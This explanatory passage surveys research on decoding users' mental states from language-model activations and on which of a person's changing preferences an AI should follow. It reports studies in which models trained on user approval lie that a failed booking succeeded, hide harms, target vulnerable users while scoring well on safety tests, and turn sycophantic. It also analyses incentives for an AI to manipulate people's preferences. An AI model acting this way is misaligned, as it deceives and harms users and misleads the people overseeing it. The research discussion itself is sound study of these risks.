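*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that simple probes can classify emotions accurately from a model's activations. The emotion in a user's message remained detectable for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the model's reply. That information could persist too long. If Ana starts out angry and then calms down, a good reading should change with her, but the study didn't test conversations with many turns. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) used activations to predict writers' distress, empathy and mood, both as states that change and as averages for each person. Adding a representation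 of the writer to that of the text gave the best predictions. These results don't show that a chatbot would use the same information when replying.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reported that linear probes can decode what different agents believe, and that changing these representations can affect how a model reasons about others' mental states. Extraction would need to separate Ana's beliefs from the AI's own so that the AI could tell her a storm is coming when she hasn't heard about it.

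Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied what models assume a user hopes to get from the conversation, which is closer to a goal. They asked language models to score each message for whether its writer seemed to want information, reassurance, objectivity and so on, then trained probes to find the same assumptions in the models' activations. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how much a model flattered and reassured the user, mostly in the expected way, though the direction for wanting objectivity had the opposite effect. The models therefore seem to use this information, but a direction's label doesn't always predict its effect.

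These assumptions may still be wrong. Annotators rated GPT-4o's descriptions of users 4.3 out of 5 on average, but the annotators were not the users themselves. In a user study by Cheng and colleagues, people wanted objective information more often when they asked an AI a question than when they asked another person the same question. Language models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for this difference, so they too often assume that a user wants comfort. If Ana asks her sister "Was I wrong to cancel?", she may want reassurance, but she might want an objective answer when she asks an assistant the same question. The words are identical in both cases, so an assistant couldn't tell from them alone what she wants, however well it interpreted them.

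### Asking a second model what the first one represents

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible approach called LatentQA, in which a second language model, the decoder, receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, another language model writes a prompt that contains some attribute or goal, along with a question about the prompt and the correct answer. Developers give the prompt to the first model and record its activations, and the decoder learns to answer the question from them. One limitation the review lists is that the decoder may not generalise well beyond such examples.

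*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the truth about a user from the model's "revealed belief", which is what the model's behaviour implies about the user. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate, the model may answer in euros, which reveals an assumption about where they live. Choi and colleagues trained decoders on synthetic examples in which the revealed belief matched the intended attribute, then tested them on real conversations from the PRISM dataset.

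In these conversations, the decoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. If men and women are about equally common in the data, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at detecting the model's assumption about the user's gender than the user's actual gender.

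A reading of Ana's wish would have the same two sources of error. Suppose the model is right about whether she wants the trip 80% of the time, and the decoder reads the model correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The decoder then gives the right answer about Ana with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel. A perfect decoder would raise the figure to 0.80, but raising it further would require the model to have a better estimate of her.

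Choi and colleagues also tested whether the information the decoder read affected the model's behaviour. They adjusted the activations until the decoder's output changed to a different attribute, such as another country, and the model's behaviour changed too. This worked reliably only with a decoder connected to all the layers. A decoder connected to one middle layer often read attributes well but couldn't steer the model reliably, so accurate reading alone doesn't show that a developer has found what causes the model's behaviour.

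*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends LatentQA by training decoders on a wider range of questions and testing them on tasks very different from those in their training. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a step that reduces the activations to a small number of active concepts before the decoder answers. The paper reports better results than from LatentQA or from asking the model directly, and the decoders could reveal some information that models fail to report about themselves.

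But a decoder may give correct answers without reading a model of the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a decoder could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. It would then be inferring Ana's wishes from her messages, and could be right about her even if the assistant's network had no estimate of her wishes. The human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* similarly passes its tests without translating the network's knowledge.

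Comparing the decoder's answers with the model's revealed beliefs doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the decoder reconstructs the text and forms its own impression of the person. Choi and colleagues' decoder starts with the same weights as the model it examines, so it would probably form the same stereotyped impression from the same text. Their better evidence comes from editing circuits inside the model. The decoder predicted how the edits would change the model's behaviour, although its training had included no such edits. A decoder that only recovered the text couldn't have done this, because the text was the same with or without the edits.

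### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies ran all three tests on a real person's changing wishes. The letter machines have known hidden states, but they aren't people. The project with switched users replaced one invented person with another. PRISM has real users, but Choi and colleagues compared the readings with fixed facts such as gender. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models use their assumptions about users' aims, but not whether the readings stay accurate when a user's aims change.

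*AttuneBench* (2026) has collected much of the data that such an experiment needs. Its participants talk to a language model and label each turn of their own conversation, including their emotional state. The benchmark scores how well other models infer these labels from the conversation. Researchers could run the same conversations through an open model, read its activations after every turn and compare the readings with the participants' labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* makes a related but still preliminary proposal to use a large model's internal representations to work out what the people evaluating an AI believe about its behaviour.

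To separate Ana's wishes from her style, researchers would need conversations that include messages where the two conflict. Suppose she sounds cheerful on 80% of the days when she wants to go and flat on 80% of the days when she doesn't. A probe that detects only her tone would be right 80% of the time, but wrong on every day when her tone doesn't match her wish. Researchers would need to report those days separately. They would also need to edit the representation the probe reads and check whether the assistant's bookings change.

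They would also need days when Ana changes her mind but writes nothing, to check whether the reading becomes less certain as the date advances.

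## Should the AI follow present, earlier or better-informed preferences?

Even if an assistant passed that experiment and its model of what Ana currently wanted were always accurate, it would still need a rule for which of her wants to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An up-to-date model of her preferences would correctly show that she wants fast food, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should order it.

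The AI could follow her present preferences and order the food, or follow her earlier preferences and refuse. If it followed earlier preferences, developers would have to choose a reference time, the moment at which a person's preferences are the ones the AI should act on. The AI could instead work out what she would want if all her beliefs about her health were accurate, and follow that.

### How an AI can gain by changing the person

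Following present preferences sounds like the safest choice, but it can reward an AI for altering them. To show this, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step for a reward. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
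- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after the AI takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), how good a person in cognitive state θ judges that step to be

Here θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including her beliefs and emotions, so it is close to what we have called her mental state. θ was fixed in CIRL, but in a DR-MDP it can change, including through the AI's actions. A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens while she is in another, as Alice did when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. The AI therefore needs a rule for which cognitive state's judgement to use at each step.

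In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob judges the two actions like this:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. He starts in his natural state, so over n steps the totals are

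Always show them: −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100n − 200

Never show them: 10n

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and converting Bob scores 0. Over three steps, converting Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. The AI has a perfect model of Bob throughout and gives him what he wants at every step except the first.

Converting Bob would still give a higher total after 13 steps if he changed his −100 to −1,000 to show that he really hates the idea. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his further. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up the scores assumes that different versions of a person share a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether one exists.

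They also prove a more general result for settings with two cognitive states, where the AI can move the person from the first to the second but not back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average satisfaction it can reach afterwards is higher than the best average it can reach without the change.

To address extraction, a commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposed that the AI value whatever Ana turns out to want, which would give it a reason to ask her. But if the AI can affect what she turns out to want, it also has a reason to change her preferences.

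Making the AI plan only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it causes problems in another of the examples, where a recommender can offer clickbait. Users enjoy clickbait more at first, but it makes them lose trust in the system's recommendations. A system that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

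### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how differently they work. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts at each step | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek |
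|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
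| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One version of him that developers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The last rule allows a policy π only if every reachable version of the person expects to do at least as well with it as with an AI that does nothing:

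EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other passing policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. This protects people well, but in Bob's and Derek's cases it permits only doing nothing. The constrained rule has the same weakness in most of the examples.

People don't always want an AI that does nothing, either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while her AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. When tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her the next time she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would nudge her, but hardly anyone would convert him. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so by those people's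 standards it must get one of them wrong. The real-time rule nudges Diana and converts Bob, while the initial rule does neither.

The numbers omit the information that separates the two cases. This presumably includes how the change comes about and whether Bob and Diana could look back on it with all the facts and still approve. Developers could add such information to the model, but they would first have to decide what makes a change legitimate.

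### What happens when developers train on approval

Bob is a made-up example, but developers do train language models on users' approval, which is a judgement by the user's present self. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talk to simulated users, trained it towards replies that received a thumbs-up and away from those that received a thumbs-down, and repeated the process several times.

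In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get bad feedback. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, in one case by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. An assistant that did this to Ana could make her stop wanting to travel, and an up-to-date model of her preferences would then correctly show that she no longer wanted to go.

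In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoke for the first time. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and the users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because users who went ahead always had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

Their most worrying result came from a therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Mixing safety data into the training did little to stop this but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

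This was a small model from 2024, and language models played the users, some of whom the researchers had described as gullible. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation, but they don't measure how common it is among real users. They do show a risk in tracking people well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that a system that can model someone's values and weaknesses can also predict which arguments will persuade her. Over time, it could shift her preferences in ways that benefit somebody else.

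In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too much. *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' approval, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which may have contributed to the problem together with other changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that users later regret, but it wouldn't help Bob, because his long-term satisfaction is what makes converting him worthwhile.

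More recent work suggests caution about such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers tried to predict users' reactions and train on the predictions. They found the predictions unsuitable for direct optimisation, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Users also often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. The developers now use the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. An assistant trained directly on such a signal could learn to stop asking Ana what she wants.

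*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preference data. When people compare two answers and prefer the one that agrees with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training an AI with that reward model makes it agree more. Human feedback may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before they were trained on human feedback, and a later test that failed to reproduce this on OpenAI's base models. It also cites a study of 11 models. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

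Agreeing with Ana may change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak beforehand. If Ana mentions a slight doubt about the trip and the assistant backs it, the assistant could help turn that doubt into a settled wish to stay at home.

### Fixing a reference time

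An AI can't change what Ana wanted last year. Several proposals therefore base the AI's goal on what a person wanted before the AI could have influenced her.

In PreDCA, a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the AI searches its world model for its "precursors", the agents who could have prevented it from running. It then identifies the user among them, infers the user's goals from how she acted, and pursues those goals. The proposal builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that also inspired *Finding Goals in the World Model*. Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts from a past interval in which a person received a question and wrote an answer. The AI works out what that person would have written in answer to a different question. Each answer can feed into the next question, so the imagined person can reflect for much longer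 than the original interval before she settles on a goal for the AI. Both proposals are theoretical, and both need an AI that can find a particular person in its world model.

Judging every step by Bob's preferences at a fixed reference time removes the AI's reason to convert him. If the AI uses the preferences Bob has in his natural state, showing him conspiracy theories for n steps scores −100n and doing nothing scores 10n, so doing nothing is better however far ahead the AI plans.

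Following earlier preferences also changes the problem of staying in sync. Ana's wishes on 1 March are fixed, so the AI doesn't have to track changes in them. It can also use her later messages to improve its estimate of them, which is smoothing rather than filtering. But after 1 March, the AI can only ask Ana what she remembers wanting. If it asks in October, she may misremember, or the AI may have influenced her since.

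An AI that follows a person's preferences from a fixed reference date ignores changes of mind that it ought to respect. Suppose that on the reference date, 1 March, Ana wants to visit her sister every month. Over the summer, her sister treats her badly, and after much thought Ana decides to stop going. An AI that still follows her preferences from 1 March would keep booking the ferry, unless those preferences already covered this case.

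An AI that follows a person's initial preferences might also try to prevent them from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and illustrate it with a cooking game in which a person and a robot work together. At first, the person likes delivering finished dishes and has no interest in putting onions into pots, but doing a task makes her enjoy it more. A robot that serves her initial preferences would have an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when cooking one would raise the team's score, because she might come to like the task.

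The choice of reference time matters too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that time, the AI keeps him one. An AI that follows Derek's initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, although he rates each step of his new life at −10. Developers could periodically move the reference time forward by learning the person's preferences again, but if the AI has influenced her by then, they will count the effects of that influence as her preferences.

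A less rigid version would let the earlier Ana delegate some decisions to her later self. She could decide in advance that the AI should follow her wishes at the time about travel and meals, but never help her take up smoking again. The delegated decisions would cover most of what an assistant does, and the AI would need an up-to-date model of her for all of them. The AI would also regain a reason to influence her in those areas. She could add that a wish doesn't count if the AI talked her into it, but the AI would then need a way to distinguish talking her into something from telling her about it.

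Another compromise, the natural shifts rule, is for the AI to follow the preferences Ana would have developed if she had never used it. The AI would respect her decision about her sister if she would have reached it alone. It would ignore anything she came to value with its help, which is a serious loss if the AI is a tutor or a therapist. Tracking also becomes harder because nobody can observe the Ana who never used the AI, so its estimate of her goes out of date as it would for a person who sends no messages.

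### What she would want if she knew

The commenter who replied to Wyeth had a different use in mind for a model of a person. An AI often infers things about parts of the world that the person hasn't seen. To act well there, it has to estimate how she would judge those parts if she had accurate beliefs about them. The commenter thought this would be more natural with a model of her that is already part of a world model than with one trained by imitation.

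Suppose Ana reads a storm alert and wants to cancel her ferry, but the weather service sent the alert by mistake. She values a calm crossing at 100, a stormy one at −200 and staying at home at 0. After reading the alert, she gives a storm a probability of 0.95, so for her the crossing is worth

0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 200 = −185

The assistant knows about the mistake and puts the probability at 0.02. With her values and its probability, the crossing is worth

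0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94

Correcting the one false belief restores her wish to travel. An imitation model that has learned to cancel after alerts would cancel.

The calculation works only if the assistant can replace Ana's beliefs while keeping her wants the same. Her cancellation alone doesn't show whether she was misled about the weather or didn't want to go. If she no longer wanted to see her sister and valued even a calm crossing at −20, she would also have cancelled, and correcting the alert wouldn't change her mind. Someone who infers her wants from her action while assuming that she knows the true weather would wrongly conclude that she no longer wanted to make the trip.

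In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine take up a similar problem. They assume that a person who acts badly is acting sensibly given mistaken beliefs about what her actions do, whereas most methods attribute such behaviour to random error or a known bias. They estimate those beliefs from her behaviour and then use them to infer what she was trying to achieve. Simulations and a small study with 12 participants supported the approach. However, it concerns beliefs about how actions work, which a person reveals repeatedly as she acts, while Ana's belief in one false alert may affect only one decision.

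Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do the same for feedback. They start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people rewarded it anyway. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could credit the reward to grasping rather than to what the hand had done. In their model, a person cares about certain features of an event, and

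her feedback = the sum, over features, of how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she likes it

true value = the sum, over features, of how strongly the feature is present × how much she likes it

Her likes are the same in both lines, so an AI that knows her beliefs can learn those likes from the first line and use them in the second.

This can fail if her beliefs always come in the same combinations. Suppose Ana thinks every direct ferry crossing is calm, and she rates such a crossing 8. She might value directness at 8 and calm at 0, or directness at 3 and calm at 5. When the assistant finds a direct ferry in rough weather, it can't tell whether she would rate it 8 or 3. It needs her reaction to a crossing she believes is direct but rough. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about everything she observes cover, in a precise linear sense,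 the combinations of features that can really occur.

The theorem assumes that the AI knows her features, her beliefs and her exact ratings. Lang and Forré admit that nobody can specify a person's beliefs this precisely, so they work out when a less precise model can replace the exact one. Separating beliefs from wants is still subject to the limits on inferring preferences from behaviour, because somebody has to assume how the two combine to produce a choice.

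Where the separation works, it removes an AI's reason to hide bad news from Ana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the AI could score every step as she would judge it if her beliefs were correct, so that it would gain nothing merely because she believed something false. In practice, though, the AI has to use its own view of which beliefs are correct. Given Ana's values, the crossing is worth taking only if the chance of a storm is below one third. If the AI is wrong about the alert, it sends her into the storm she was trying to avoid.

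Acting on Ana's informed preference without telling her would also be strange, even if the assistant were right about it. She would find that she still had a ticket for a ferry she thought was sailing into a storm. When she can be reached, the assistant should tell her about the mistake and let her decide. It needs to work out what she would want if she were better informed mainly when she can't be reached, or when there is too much to tell her.

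### When facts change what she values

One objection to following better-informed preferences is that new information can change what a person cares about. Suppose Ana has never thought about porpoises, then watches a film about how ferries on her route disturb them and starts to care. An AI could work out her informed preference by adding the facts about porpoises to her beliefs while keeping her values as they were before the film. She would still take the ferry, because those values didn't include porpoises. Or the AI could simulate her learning the facts, in which case she might cancel. Both procedures are ways to work out what Ana would want if she knew the facts, but they can give different results.

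The two procedures give the same result for the false alert, since hearing about a mistaken message is unlikely to change what Ana cares about. Their results diverge as the amount of information grows. The order in which she receives the information could also matter, if a moving film about porpoises makes her less receptive to a later argument about island jobs that depend on the ferry.

Philosophers have tried to settle this by describing an ideal judge. Carroll and colleagues quote Richard Brandt, whose ideal observer is "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Yudkowsky proposed a related ideal: what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues count this as a privileged reward, since someone has to decide that this version of a person has authority over the others. They doubt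 that anyone could put a real person into such a state to ask her, and question whether she has a single "true reward function" to find. If Ana is afraid of the sea, a calm version of her who feels no fear may also be a poor judge of whether she should sail, because her fear might matter to that decision.

A limited correction is easier to defend than a prediction of what Ana would want after learning everything, which nobody can check. The assistant can predict what she would want tonight if she learned that the alert was false, and developers could check such predictions on occasions when she does hear the news.

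In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, rather than with a person's present, earlier or better-informed preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on the standards for a good assistant. The paper argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic thing for an AI to serve. People may also hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale, and it isn't clear what alignment with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict between contexts.

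On this view, the assistant doesn't need to work out which version of Ana has authority. A good travel agent would tell her that the alert was a mistake, wouldn't exaggerate the weather to hide a failed booking, and would accept her decision. Carroll and colleagues give this some support by observing that people help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. But "good assistant" needs a definition too, and reasonable people disagree about whether a good assistant would order Alice's fast food.

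Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how an AI affects people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. This suggests that it may be a mistake to use the same reference time for every layer. An assistant could follow what Ana wants for dinner now but be much slower to act on an apparent change in her values, particularly if the change followed a long conversation with the assistant. Sorting her wishes into layers would take judgement, since a sudden refusal to visit her sister could be a mood or a change in what she values.

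A later version, also titled *Constructive Alignment* (2026), holds that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Even a question can influence someone. The workshop paper cites experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the matching death rate. Similarly, Ana may answer differently if the assistant asks whether she still wants to go given a 98% chance of calm seas than if it mentions a 2% chance of a storm.

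Developers therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real use of language models, flags conversations in which the AI gives confident moral judgements instead of helping the user clarify her own values. By that standard, the assistant may tell Ana that the alert was false and ask whether this changes anything, but it shouldn't tell her that a good sister would go.
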